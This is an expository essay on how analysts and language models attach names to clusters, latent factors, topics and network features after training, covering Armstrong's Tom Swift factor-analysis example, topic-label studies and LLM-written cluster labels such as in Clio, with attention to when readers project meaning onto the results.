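# Naming what a model has learned: how clusters, factors and features get their meanings, and when readers supply the meaning themselves

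## How a learned parameter gets a name

A statistical or machine-learning model consists largely of numbers that a computer sets by fitting the model to data. Some of these numbers have a meaning from the start. When a bank fits a formula to its past loans, the number that multiplies income is the weight of income, because the analyst put income there. Many others come without a meaning, and people name them after looking at the results. A program sorts a shop's customers into groups numbered 1 to 6, and someone later names one group "bargain hunters". A psychologist reduces twenty questionnaire items to three scores and names one of them "extraversion". A language model, which is a network that learns to continue text, holds thousands of internal quantities that rise and fall with the text it processes, and a researcher names one of them "sarcasm".

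A learned parameter here means any number or vector set by fitting a model to data, including cluster assignments, factor scores and directions inside a network. A label is the word or sentence someone attaches to a parameter to say what it stands for. Post-hoc interpretation means giving a parameter its meaning after training, when nothing in training required it to have that meaning. Psychologists were already arguing about this practice in the 1930s, and language models now label the internal parts of other language models. People act on these labels. A company plans its advertising around customers labelled "bargain hunters", and an engineer who believes some internal quantity tracks sarcasm may build a filter on it. Whether people should act on a label depends on how much of it came from the data and how much from the person who wrote it.

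### What fitting leaves open

Clustering is the simplest case. Suppose six customers placed 1, 2, 3, 20, 21 and 25 orders last year, and we use the k-means algorithm to divide them into two clusters, or groups of items with similar measurements. The algorithm picks two starting centres, assigns each customer to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its customers, and repeats the last two steps until no customer changes group. It ends with {1, 2, 3} around a centre of 2 and {20, 21, 25} around a centre of 22. The algorithm reduces the sum of squared distances from customers to their centres, which is 16 at the end. The sum would be the same if the clusters' numbers were swapped, and a second run from other starting centres may well swap them, so "cluster 2" may be a different group of customers in each run.

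The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters. With three, the best split puts the customer with 25 orders in a group alone, and the sum drops to 2.5. With six, it is zero. Adding clusters never makes the best fit worse, so the sum alone cannot determine how many to use. *Segmentation and Targeting Analytics*, a textbook chapter, lists "business judgment" alongside two numerical aids for choosing. An analyst who called the two groups "occasional" and "regular" buyers and then switches to three needs a new name for the customer with 25 orders, although that customer's behaviour has not changed.

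Latent factors leave more choice in what to name them. A latent factor is an unobserved quantity that a model infers because it helps explain many observed values at once. Suppose a website collects ratings of short notes, and a model gives every rater and every note a pair of coordinates so that their dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) predicts the rating. A rater at (1, 0) and a note at (0.8, 0.2) have the dot product 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Rotating both by 45 degrees moves the rater to about (0.71, 0.71) and the note to about (0.42, 0.71), but their dot product is still 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

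Adding a second rater at (0, 1) shows how the turn changes the names. If the first rater likes notes about the economy and the second likes notes about health, then before the turn each rater sits on a separate axis, and an analyst would call the axes "economy" and "health". After the turn, the raters are at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). They have opposite values on the first axis and the same value on the second, so an analyst would more likely call the first "economy against health" and the second "generally helpful". Every predicted rating is the same in both versions, so no number of ratings could show which pair of names is right. The predictions stay the same for any rotation R because RᵀR is the identity, so (Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u·v. There are infinitely many such rotations, and reversing an axis doesn't change the fit either. Community Notes, the system on the social network X in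 which users rate one another's notes, has to handle a version of this problem in daily use.

Inside a language model, each piece of text produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A direction is a vector in the space of those activations, and a text scores high on it when its activations point that way. In a toy network with three activations, a text with activations (3, 1, 2) scores 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4 on the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), while one with activations (1, 5, 0) scores 0.6. The space has infinitely many directions, and each gives every text a score, so a reader can find top-scoring texts for any direction, whether or not the network uses it.

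A sparse autoencoder (SAE) narrows the choice of axes. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of many. In a common version, training penalises both reconstruction error and total activity. A feature is one of those units together with its direction. If the activations are (2, 3), two units pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild them at strengths 2 and 3, for a total of 5. One unit pointing along (0.55, 0.83) can do it at strength 3.6, so the penalty favours that single unit, if the researcher has allowed enough units to include it. The penalty removes most of the freedom to rotate the axes, since rotated axes would usually need more units at once. The numbering of the units is still arbitrary, the researcher still chooses how many there are, and the training objective doesn't specify what any of them means.

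### From the extreme cases to a word

Analysts usually find names in much the same way across fields. They look at the most typical members of a cluster, the questionnaire items most strongly tied to a factor, or the inputs on which a feature scores highest, called its top-activating examples. They then propose a word for what these cases seem to share and use it in later charts and meetings. *Consulting against Culture* (Cuciurean-Zapan, 2023) quotes Lawrence Gibson's 2001 description of a "creative analyst" who simplifies complex data with "rich names" such as "striver" or "foot soldier". Commercial segmentations of the whole American population have names like "Survivors" and "Big City Blues". Cuciurean-Zapan observes that such segments become the main way companies deal with their customers and can turn into social facts. By then, few of the people who use the names have seen the numbers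 behind them.

The summary an analyst uses to name a cluster can itself be misleading. In *How to Support Customer Segmentation with Useful Cluster Descriptions*, Witschel, Loo and Riesen used k-means to divide 8,000 people from a charity's mailing data into 15 clusters, based on 35 attributes. The program describes each cluster by its centroid, which gives the mean of every numerical attribute and the most common value of every other attribute. One cluster had a mean age of 53.15, but people between 50 and 60 were not its predominant age group, so "people in their fifties" would be a natural but misleading label. "Town dwellers" would be similarly misleading for another cluster, in which a town was the most common kind of neighbourhood but only 37% of the members lived in one. Witschel and colleagues also tested different cluster descriptions on 46 students, including a decision tree that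 puts the attributes that best separate a cluster from everyone else at the top. They concluded that the tree was both easy to read and likely to lead to correct conclusions.

It is harder to find out how people settle on a segment, because the finished slide does not record their discussion. For his doctoral thesis in sociology, *The Role of Practical Reasoning and Typification in Consumer Analytics Work*, Clarke (2016) studied colleagues at a regional Google office who built audiences for advertisers. For the part on segments, he sat in on 20 internal meetings, with 52 participants, over 15 months. In one meeting, an analyst presented a model that grouped mobile visitors to an advertiser's site by the kinds of page they viewed. Use of the store locator stood out among these visitors, especially at weekends. A second analyst and a client manager then discussed how the advertiser would react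 to the idea. The second analyst pointed out that it would fail if the advertiser gave all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement clicked, and wondered whether they could find another approach. The group decided what the segment was good for, and how to present it, by imagining the client's reaction. Nobody questioned the statistics, ran another test or called an advertiser.

Clarke's thesis also describes how the team presented Google's preset advertising audiences, which are based on lifestyle interests. With clients, the team called some of these audiences "hand-raisers", meaning users who have expressed a qualified interest in a product or brand. A client manager admitted that the team could not target exactly those people. The label overstates the data, since an interest in sport does not show that someone has asked to hear about a television. Clarke thinks the team was tailoring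 its language to the client's focus and aptitude, and he sees no intent to conceal. His segments came from web analytics and preset filters, and he does not show that a clustering algorithm produced them, so the study is evidence about how descriptions of groups came to be accepted in one company, not about k-means itself.

A name can be chosen before or after the analysis. Market researchers distinguish a priori segments, which somebody defines before looking at the data ("customers over 65"), from post hoc segments, which come out of the analysis. *Segmentation and Targeting Analytics* places naming after k-means, next to profiling and validation. The order affects what can count as a mistake. Engineers train a spam filter on messages that people have already marked as spam. The filter's score may still track something else, such as one prolific sender's address, but training has pushed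 it towards those marks, and anybody can count its errors against them. Clustering has no such marks, and *UX Challenges in Implementing an Interactive B2B Customer Segmentation Tool* (2025) defines unsupervised learning, which includes clustering, by the lack of predefined labels or categories for the output. If an analyst looks at cluster 4 and calls it "spam", nothing in the fit could contradict the name. A name chosen before training is not necessarily accurate either. The "experts" in mixture-of-experts language models were called that before training began, and training did not require them to become experts in anything.

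### Tom Swift and the metal boxes

Post-hoc names are hard to judge with real data because nobody knows the right answer. Armstrong (1967) avoided this problem in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* by inventing a case. Tom Swift is an operations researcher at the American Metals Company, which has received 63 unfamiliar metal objects and wants a short, comprehensive way to classify them. Swift knows some factor analysis and has a large staff, but he has not read the literature in geometry, metallurgy or economics.

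The objects are solid rectangular boxes, seven from each of nine metals: aluminium, steel, lead, magnesium, gold, copper, silver, tin and zinc. Armstrong drew their sizes at random, using whole numbers from 1 to 4 for thickness and width and from 1 to 6 for length, with width at least equal to thickness and length at least equal to width. Swift's staff measured eleven things about each box: thickness, width, length, volume, density, weight, total surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length, the length of the internal diagonal, and cost per pound. They took every measurement separately. For example, they found the volume by submerging the box in a tub of water. Swift does not know that the true factors are thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound, which contain all the information in the eleven measurements. Volume is thickness × width × length, weight is volume × density,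 and the other four measurements follow from the three dimensions.

Swift ran a principal components analysis, which finds weighted sums of the measurements that carry as much of their variance as possible. He kept the components with an eigenvalue above 1.0, meaning they carried more variance than a single measurement does. He rotated them with the axes at right angles because he believed that basic factors are independent of one another. He then interpreted each factor by the measurements with a loading above 0.70 in absolute value. A loading measures how strongly a measurement goes with a factor. The three resulting factors together accounted for 90.7% of the variance.

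| Swift's name | Measurements and loadings | True quantities involved |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | thickness −0.94, volume −0.93, surface area −0.86, width −0.74, weight −0.72, edge length −0.70 | thickness, width, length, density |
| Intensity | density 0.96, cost per pound 0.92 | density, cost per pound |
| Shortness | length −0.95, internal diagonal −0.88, cross-sectional area −0.74 | length, width, thickness |

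Each name is a reasonable description of its row. Thick, bulky, heavy boxes score low on the first factor, so a high score means something small, and "compactness" is an acceptable name, though even Swift thought it fit loosely. He found "intensity" easily. Yet the analysis found three factors where there are five, and two of the names hide the fact that their factors combine separate properties. "Compactness" combines thickness and width, and "intensity" combines a physical property of a metal with its price. Armstrong suspected that a science that went on to measure intensity, shortness and compactness would have advanced much more slowly than one without these concepts.

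Swift could not have detected the problem from the high figure for variance explained, which measures how well three numbers summarise these 63 boxes. A summary can be good even if its parts correspond to nothing in particular. Armstrong gives the example of volume and surface area, which correlate at 0.969 in the data. Swift would conclude that they measure the same thing and that he could drop one, but a thin box can have the same surface area as a cube with far less volume.

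Swift could have got a better result by breaking his own rule and keeping a fourth factor, whose eigenvalue was 0.55. Rotation would then have given separate factors for thickness, length and width, with density and cost per pound still combined as "intensity". Armstrong remarks that this version looks very reasonable to readers, who know the theory, but that Swift had no particular reason to prefer it. Swift instead ordered measurements of hardness, melting point, reflectivity and six other properties, which brought him to 20 variables. Five factors explained almost 90% of the variance, and with much difficulty he named them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Length loaded on the last factor at −0.92, with the same sign as before, so by his earlier logic he should have named it "shortness" again.

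### What better method repairs

For Armstrong the moral was that factor analysis can help to evaluate a theory which somebody has written down beforehand, and that without one Swift had no means of judging his results. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, replied that the fault lay with Swift's choices, which many published psychologists were still making. They list six:

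- He used principal components, which mix shared variance with noise, where he needed factor analysis, which models the variance that measurements have in common.
- He let the eigenvalue rule alone decide the number of factors.
- He forced the factors to be uncorrelated.
- He ignored every loading below an arbitrary cutoff.
- He had only one measurement of cost per pound, and a factor shared between measurements needs at least two.
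- He fed products such as volume into a method that assumes straight-line relations.

The third of these is clearly right and easy to check. Armstrong's rule made width at least equal to thickness, and length at least equal to width, so the three could not be independent. Swift's right-angled axes, which assume uncorrelated factors, therefore contradicted his data. Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes by the same rule and found correlations of 0.60 between thickness and width, 0.37 between width and length, and 0.22 between thickness and length.

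Swift's own data no longer existed, so Preacher and MacCallum used a table of correlations that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker had built along the same lines in 1970. They first repeated Swift's procedure and got nearly his result. Then they redid the analysis properly. They plotted the eigenvalues to look for the last large drop and compared them with eigenvalues from random numbers (parallel analysis). Both checks pointed to four factors. They also let the axes tilt, which permits loadings above 1. Thickness, width and length each had a loading above 1 on a separate factor and close to zero on the others. Density loaded at 1.00 on the fourth factor and cost per pound at 0.75. Volume, surface area and the remaining variables loaded on the three dimension factors roughly as expected from geometry. An analyst who didn't know Swift's study could correctly name the first three factors from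 these loadings.

This large repair shows that Armstrong had not proved factor analysis useless, but it does not fix the fourth factor. Density and cost per pound are still combined in the corrected solution, and Preacher and MacCallum suggest that Swift would have been safer to accept a combined "density/cost per pound" factor. That factor describes the table accurately but is false of metals, since lead, which was in the sample, is heavy and cheap. Each metal has one density and presumably one price, so the 63 boxes supply only nine independent observations of how the two are related, and gold is one of the nine. Rotation cannot separate two quantities that happened to vary together in the data, but adding more metals could, as could a reader who knows some economics.

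The choice of four factors also depended partly on how easily they could be named. Preacher and MacCallum say that the final decision depends on how interpretable the rotated solutions are, and they dropped a fifth factor partly because it added nothing to interpretability. This made little difference here, because two numerical checks had already agreed on four factors and the fifth was weak. But if analysts routinely keep the solution they can name most easily, the ease of naming is no longer evidence that the solution is right.

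They could see that the repair had worked because they knew the dimensions of the boxes. Their second example had no known answer to check against. It used 24 ability tests that 145 Illinois schoolchildren took in the 1930s, and the improved method gave four factors that they read as verbal ability, speed and numerical ability, spatial ability, and memory. They point out that this result closely matches two earlier analyses of the same children's scores. The match shows that the pattern survives a change of method, but not whether "memory" is the right word for the fourth factor.

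### Projected meaning

Swift's factors at least reflected something about boxes, but those in Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), *On the interpretation of factor analysis*, came from random numbers. Armstrong and Soelberg took the numbers from a printed table, assigned them to 20 trait names before the analysis, and presented them as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors. The standard procedure gave nine factors that explained 71% of the variance and were easy to name, such as sincerity, reliability, docility and tactfulness. They called the first factor fascism because it had negative loadings for "sensitive" and "democratic" and a positive one for "responsible". Before revealing that the data were random, they noted that they could also recall published studies that supported the solution.

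No learned parameter in that study stood for anything, so all the meaning came from the people reading it. Projected meaning is meaning that comes from the reader's expectations and that the reader would have found whatever the parameter did. The second condition is needed because a label can suit the reader's expectations and still be correct. "Thickness" is such a label in the repaired analysis, since other data would have led the reader to another word. Most labels probably fall somewhere between "thickness" and "fascism". Swift's "intensity", for example, described a real correlation among nine metals, but the unity it implied came from his vocabulary.

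Practitioners are fooled almost as easily as students. Bottomley and Nairn (2004), in *Blinded by science*, showed managers customer segments from a real survey and segments from random data. Managers who saw only the cluster centroids and demographic profiles rated the random segments just as useful as the real ones. IJMR's *Managerial consequences of inadequately validating cluster analysis solutions*, an editor's account of the experiment, reports that there were 142 participants, all on a marketing programme at a British business school, and that expertise changed the size of the effects more than their nature. Adding enough meaningless information could make the managers doubtful. They were judging usefulness on paper, and a real marketing team with a budget at stake might look harder, or might, like the one in Clarke's meetings, look mainly at what the client would accept.

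A convincing label proves little, so the evidence for it has to come from something other than the reading that produced it. Armstrong and Soelberg proposed splitting the sample in two and fitting each half separately, which shows whether the same parameter comes back. A held-out test uses data not used in the fitting or naming, and checks whether somebody who has only the label can predict where the parameter will be high. An external criterion is an independent measurement of the thing the label names, such as measuring Swift's boxes with a ruler, and shows whether the parameter follows that thing or something that usually goes with it. A random control applies the same interpretation procedure to shuffled data, random directions or an untrained network, to show how good a label one gets when nothing was learned. In a language model, researchers can also use steering, which means adding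 a direction to the model's activations or subtracting it, and check whether the output changes as one would expect from the name.

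## Topics and conversation clusters: naming groups of texts

Tom Swift had to turn columns of loadings into words. Analysts who sort texts have an easier start, because the model they usually use returns lists of words. A list such as "tax, budget, deficit, spending" seems to have an obvious name, so the naming step is easy to overlook. Naming is also easy to study, because anyone who can read the lists can take part in the experiments.

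### What a topic model returns

A topic model describes each document in a collection as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The analyst chooses the number of topics, and the fitting procedure then looks for topics and mixtures that make the words in the documents probable. The best-known version is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which dates from 2003.

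Suppose topic 1 gives the word "vote" a probability of 0.20 and topic 2 gives it 0.01. If a document is 30% topic 1 and 70% topic 2, the probability that a word drawn from it is "vote" is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067. In general,

p(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d,k) · φ(k,w)

where θ(d,k) is the share of topic k in document d and φ(k,w) is the probability of word w in topic k. The order of words in a document plays no part. Words that keep turning up in the same documents tend to get high probabilities in the same topic, which is why topics often look like subjects.

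A topic model produces numbered, unnamed topics. To name one, the analyst sorts its words by probability, reads the first ten or twenty, perhaps looks at the documents with the largest share of that topic, and writes a phrase. The analyst doesn't read the rest of the vocabulary, which is often thousands of words.

### A label with a history in it

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, used LDA to trace how computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, changed between 1978 and 2006. They worked with about 12,500 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's public archive. They ran LDA with 100 topics and kept 36 that they found relevant. To cover the field better, they chose seed words by hand for ten more topics, and then used all 46 as the starting point for a second run of 100. Finally they labelled topics by hand and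 printed the ten most frequent words for 43 of them. Three of the entries are:

| Label | Ten most frequent words |
|---|---|
| Classical MT | japanese, method, case, sentence, analysis, english, dictionary, figure, japan, word |
| Statistical MT | english, word, alignment, language, source, target, sentence, machine, bilingual, mt |
| Categorial Grammar | proof, formula, graph, logic, calculus, axioms, axiom, theorem, proofs, lambek |

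Hall and colleagues tracked each topic over time by averaging its share across all the papers from each year. If a year had only three papers, with 60%, 20% and 10% of a topic, that topic's strength would be 30%. By this measure, "Classical MT" (MT is machine translation) gave way to "Statistical MT", and they wrote that the topics suggested to them a paradigm shift in translation.

The word list for "Statistical MT" supports the name well. Statistical systems learn from texts paired with their translations, and "alignment", "source", "target" and "bilingual" are all terms from that work. No word in the other list means "classical". Someone new to the field who saw "japanese", "dictionary" and "japan" might have called the topic "Japanese language processing". Readers would then take the same numbers as a decline in papers about Japanese, not as evidence that one method of translation had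 replaced another.

Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, object that Hall and colleagues claimed a paradigm shift based on the two labels without explaining how they arrived at them. They also complain that neither "categorial" nor "grammar" appears in the list for "Categorial Grammar". This second complaint is weaker, because the list includes "lambek". The Lambek calculus is a well-known categorial grammar, though only a specialist is likely to see the connection.

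The conclusion about translation was probably still right, since Hall and colleagues noted that the move to statistical methods was already well known, at least anecdotally. But that knowledge probably also supplied part of the meaning of the label "Classical MT", and a reader of the published list cannot tell how much. For five other topics they printed the most heavily weighted papers, which gives readers something to check the labels against. The "Speech Recognition" topic jumped between 1989 and 1994, exactly the years when DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a speech and language workshop whose papers are in the archive. This match with an outside event supports the name, but it also shows that a topic's curve can move because the mix of papers in the archive changed. The decline of "Classical MT" may partly have a similar cause.

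Word lists remain the standard published evidence for what a topic means. *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) reviewed the 20 articles that mentioned topic models in three leading political science journals between January 2018 and January 2021. Nineteen printed word lists, and more than half reported nothing else to support the meaning of their topics. Five reported a check designed for that particular study. The researchers may well have read many documents too, but readers cannot see that. Ying and colleagues give the example of a topic with the top words health, care, access, affordable, services, coverage, healthcare, medicaid, mental and medicare. They warn that such a list may leave readers unsure whether the topic concerns "healthcare" or "reproductive rights". The choice of name would change the meaning of a finding that women in a legislature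 discuss the topic more than men do.

### Finding the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) replaced the analyst's opinion of a topic with a task that has a right answer. In this task, called word intrusion, people saw six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. Five were the topic's most probable words, and the sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they can only guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire.

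The score for a topic, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

MP = (1/S) Σₛ 1(iₛ = ω)

Here ω is the true intruder, iₛ is the word that person s chose, S is the number of people, and 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Eight people did each task, so six correct answers give 0.75, while guessing would average about 0.17. One topic from *New York Times* articles had the words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, but it was one of the topic's own words, so the topic's precision was at most 0.125.

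Topic intrusion tests the mixtures that the model assigns to documents. People saw a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics shown as eight words each. Three were the document's strongest topics, and the fourth was a weak one chosen at random. The score, called topic log odds, compares the share of the document that the model gave to the true intruder with the share it gave to the topic each person rejected:

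TLO = (1/S) Σₛ (log θ_true − log θ_chosen)

The best possible score is 0. Someone who picks a topic that makes up 20% of the document as the intruder, when the true intruder makes up 1%, contributes log(0.01/0.20), or about −3. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well because it has one clear subject, while the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored badly.

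Chang and colleagues gave both tasks to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared LDA with an older model, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), and with the correlated topic model (CTM), which allows for topics that tend to occur together. They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed proper names first, because the tasks had required too much encyclopaedic knowledge in early trials. They also set aside 20% of the documents to compute held-out likelihood, the usual measure of quality. This is the probability that a fitted model gives to the words of documents it was not fitted to.

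With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the average log probability of a word was −7.39 for CTM and −7.43 for LDA, or roughly one in 1,610 and one in 1,680. CTM had the best likelihood in three of the six combinations of collection and number of topics, and in five it ranked the words that actually occur highest. But people were worst at finding the intruding word in CTM's topics, and in most cases they were best at it with LDA's. Across the fitted models, people tended to find the intruding word less often as likelihood rose. Chang and colleagues suggest that models with more topics divide the material more finely than people find useful.

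They also mention that CTM may have faced a harder test, because its topics are correlated and an intruder from a closely related topic may be harder to spot. The trend is also based on only nine fitted models per collection. Even so, the results show that a model can predict well and still have topics people don't recognise.

The task's difficulty depends on how the researcher picks the intruder. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) describes a version that takes intruders from topics with similar meanings, so people have to draw finer distinctions. In the paper's second task, people see words from either one topic or two and decide how many topics there are.

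### Coherent words, different names

Intrusion tasks measure coherence, which *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) treats as a reader's sense that some terms, seen together, point to an identifiable category. Nobody in these tasks sees or writes a label, and two readers can both have that sense but identify different categories.

Hingmire and colleagues give an example from survey answers about immigration. Egami and other social scientists had named one topic "Crime, small amount of jail time, then deportation" and another "No prison, deportation". The two topics' lists of ten word stems share five entries, and the list for "No prison" includes both "prison" and "sentence". Everyone would spot "piano" if we added it to either list, but that wouldn't help them tell whether the respondents wanted prison. Egami and colleagues settled on the names after careful validation and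 discussion, and someone who had only the words could hardly have reached them.

To see how people get from words to a name, Hingmire and colleagues fitted 50 LDA topics to each of three collections and selected five from each:

- research papers in computational linguistics up to 2022, with 12 participants who had some experience of the field
- US Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017, with 14 participants, only four of them recruited through personal contacts and the rest through the online panel Prolific
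- more than 227,000 exchanges about software design on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, with 10 participants from Prolific who knew some software design

Each participant saw a topic's 25 most probable words in order, without the probabilities. They rated ten statements, such as "This topic is easy to label", from 0 to 100, wrote a label and explained their answers. This gave 180 labels with explanations. Some of the labels for the same topic have little in common:

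| Some of the words shown | One participant's label | Another participant's label |
|---|---|---|
| freedom, religious, american, … cuba, liberty, war | Religious Freedom in American Government | Spanish-American War |
| health, zika, women, planned, parenthood, … ebola | Healthcare | African Aid |
| bert, fine, transformer, tuning | BERT | Large language models |

The two labels in the last row differ only in how general they are, since BERT is a particular language model. The labels in the first row describe different subjects. The participant who wrote about religious freedom treated the first two words as the most important and doubted that "cuba" and "cuban" belonged there. The one who wrote about the war started from "cuba", "cuban", "war" and "freedom", although "cuba" is fifteenth in the list and "cuban" last, and found that the religious words did not fit. The speeches date from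 years when the United States was restoring relations with Cuba, so a war of 1898 is unlikely to be their main subject.

Hingmire and colleagues explain such differences by anchoring and adjustment, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington left office may start from 1776, the year of independence, and move the date forward until it seems plausible. With a topic, a few words stand out because the reader sees them often, knows them from the subject or finds them near the top of the list. These words suggest a category, which becomes the anchor. The reader then interprets the other words to fit that category, ignores any that don't fit, and writes the label. People often adjust too little, so the label stays close to the anchor.

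The adjustment also brings in things that are not on the list. In the spring of 2024, a topic about Russia, China and Ukraine reminded participants of the war then under way, although they had been told that the speeches ended in 2017. The participant who wrote "African Aid" connected Zika, Ebola and abortion with Africa, a word that is not among the 25. That label is close to projected meaning, because so much of it came from the participant's picture of Africa. "Spanish-American War" is more mixed, because the reader supplied the war of 1898 but the word "cuba" was in the topic.

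The study has only 36 participants, many of them recruited through acquaintances, and 15 topics, so we can't infer from it how common any of these habits is, or whether experts in Senate politics would share them. One researcher coded all the explanations. The theory was drawn from those explanations, so it is itself a post-hoc interpretation and needs to be tested on new data. One participant called a topic "Logical entailment" because those two ideas came first, and said they might have chosen another name if a different term had been at the top. Another said that order hardly mattered. A good first test would be to show the same words in different orders to different people and compare the labels, which would be stronger evidence than people's own reports. The participants also had no documents to read, so they were in the position of someone looking at a published word list, while an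 analyst can open the texts.

Coherence ratings do not capture these differences. By the usual statistical guidelines, participants' ratings agreed poorly or only moderately for eight of the 15 topics. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.96 for a topic on student loans and 0.45 for the one on freedom. Hingmire and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rate how closely the words in each topic were related, from 1 to 3. When told about the data and the task, it gave both topics a 3. A newer model might rate them differently, but a number from 1 to 3 still cannot show that one reader saw a constitutional right and another saw a war.

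### Matching labels to texts

Testing a label directly requires showing it to people. Ying and colleagues designed two groups of crowdsourced tasks for this reason and tried them on Facebook posts by US senators. One group refines the intrusion tasks. In the other, workers match the researcher's labels to the topics. The workers had no part in the naming, so they can succeed only if the label conveys what the model has grouped together.

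A survey in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) is an example of such a test. Each participant read a post and saw four topic names followed by "None of the above". They could pick several names and were asked not to let their moral judgement of the writer affect the choice. Without "None of the above", participants would have had to pick a name even when all four were bad, and a poor name would have received votes because the others were worse.

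The other options matter just as much. Suppose a senator's post is about access to a clinic, and the choices are "healthcare", "defence", "farming" and "taxes". Almost everybody will choose "healthcare", whether the topic as a whole concerns insurance or reproductive rights. To distinguish between those two, the test must include both as choices. Very general labels also have an advantage, since a name like "social issues" is seldom wrong. And the workers may share the researcher's associations. If both connect Ebola with Africa, they will also agree on "African Aid".

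Checks against something outside the texts avoid this last problem. Ying and colleagues describe several from political science. In a 2010 study of senators' press releases, Grimmer found that senators who chaired a committee wrote more often about its subject, as one would expect if the topics had the right names. Another study compared topics from public meetings in India with reports from people who had observed the meetings. Ying and colleagues call such tailor-made checks the gold standard and offer their own tasks as a supplement. But each check takes a lot of work and usually covers few topics. Of the five articles in their review that used such a check, one had 450 topics and compared two of them with outside events.

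Another option is to choose the name before fitting. Eshima, Imai and Sasaki (2020), in *Keyword Assisted Topic Models*, argue that the usual practice of interpreting, merging and adjusting topics afterwards can compromise the objectivity of the findings. In their model, the researcher first writes down a concept and a few keywords for it. Each time the model draws a word from that topic, it uses a special distribution over the keywords with probability π and an ordinary distribution over the whole vocabulary with probability 1 − π. The overall probability of a word w is therefore

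(1 − π) · φ(w) + π · φ̃(w)

where φ̃ covers only the keywords. If π is 0.3, and the keyword "hospital" has probability 0.02 in the ordinary distribution and 0.5 in the special one, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.164. The data determine how large π becomes, so the model can learn that the keywords matter little.

Eshima and colleagues tested the method on congressional bills that people had already sorted by subject. The keyword model classified the bills better than LDA did, and its results depended less on the random starting point. They also used a word-set task from Ying and colleagues, including a version in which the workers could see the label. The human coding provides an external check on the topic names, which Hall and colleagues lacked for the ten topics they seeded by hand. Most of a topic's words may still come from its ordinary distribution, so a topic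 with the keyword "hospital" could fill up with words about construction budgets. But because the researcher has stated what the topic is supposed to be about, others can see the mismatch.

### When a language model writes the names

Language models now do much of this naming, both for groups of texts and, by a similar procedure, for features inside other language models. In *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web*, a typical recent example, Ricaldi, Allodi and colleagues (2026) clustered more than seven million captures of pages from hidden websites. They gave Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, the keywords and some sample documents from each cluster. The model named one cluster "Online Shopping", based on keywords that included product, bought, vendor, shipping, escrow and bitcoin. The name fits the keywords, but it leaves out that people on such markets commonly trade in illegal goods. This omission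 does little harm within a paper about the dark web, but it could badly mislead someone who sees only a chart copied from the paper.

Two people then checked every label, reworded some and merged overlapping clusters, which reduced 85 topics to 55. The naming therefore affected the measurements. Ricaldi and colleagues report how long topics persisted, and when "Market Transactions" becomes part of "Online Shopping", the combined topic lasts at least as long as the longer-lived of the two. The reduction is not an error rate, since two accurate names can describe overlapping clusters.

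In *Educational Short Videos*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fixed 16 topics in 2,169 publication records before anyone named them and ruled out changing them later, so the names could not affect the numerical results. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, separately drafted labels from each topic's 12 strongest terms and eight of its record titles. An OpenAI model also compared the draft labels to reduce overlap. Two researchers then judged each label against the same terms and titles. Their check could show that a label summarised that evidence well, but not that it suited the topic's other records. The largest topic, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the core of the field, is called "Skill Development in Educational Contexts", a name that could cover nearly any paper about educational video.

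Clio, from the AI company Anthropic, uses a language model at almost every stage. Anthropic built it to learn what people use its chatbot Claude for without having staff read the conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the pipeline works like this:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details.
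2. Another model turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and k-means divides the vectors into clusters.
3. A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. Clio gathers the clusters into larger groups, again with k-means and a language model, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories and go down to thousands of narrow ones.
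5. The analyst explores the result on a map, where colours can show, for example, how often Claude refused.

To protect privacy, Clio also drops clusters that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any whose summary still contains private information.

A reader interprets an ordinary topic model after it has been fitted, but in Clio a language model interprets every conversation before the clustering starts. If the language model is asked about the user's task, Clio will group conversations by task, and a question about mood would produce different groups. The model's usual phrasing may also matter. If it describes many different requests as "content creation", the shared description will place them close together, and a model naming the cluster will naturally call it content creation. The number of clusters has the same effect as it did for the shop's customers. Tamkin and colleagues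 single out the title "Interpret and analyze dreams, consciousness, and altered states", which joins several subjects in one name, much as Swift's "intensity" joined density and price.

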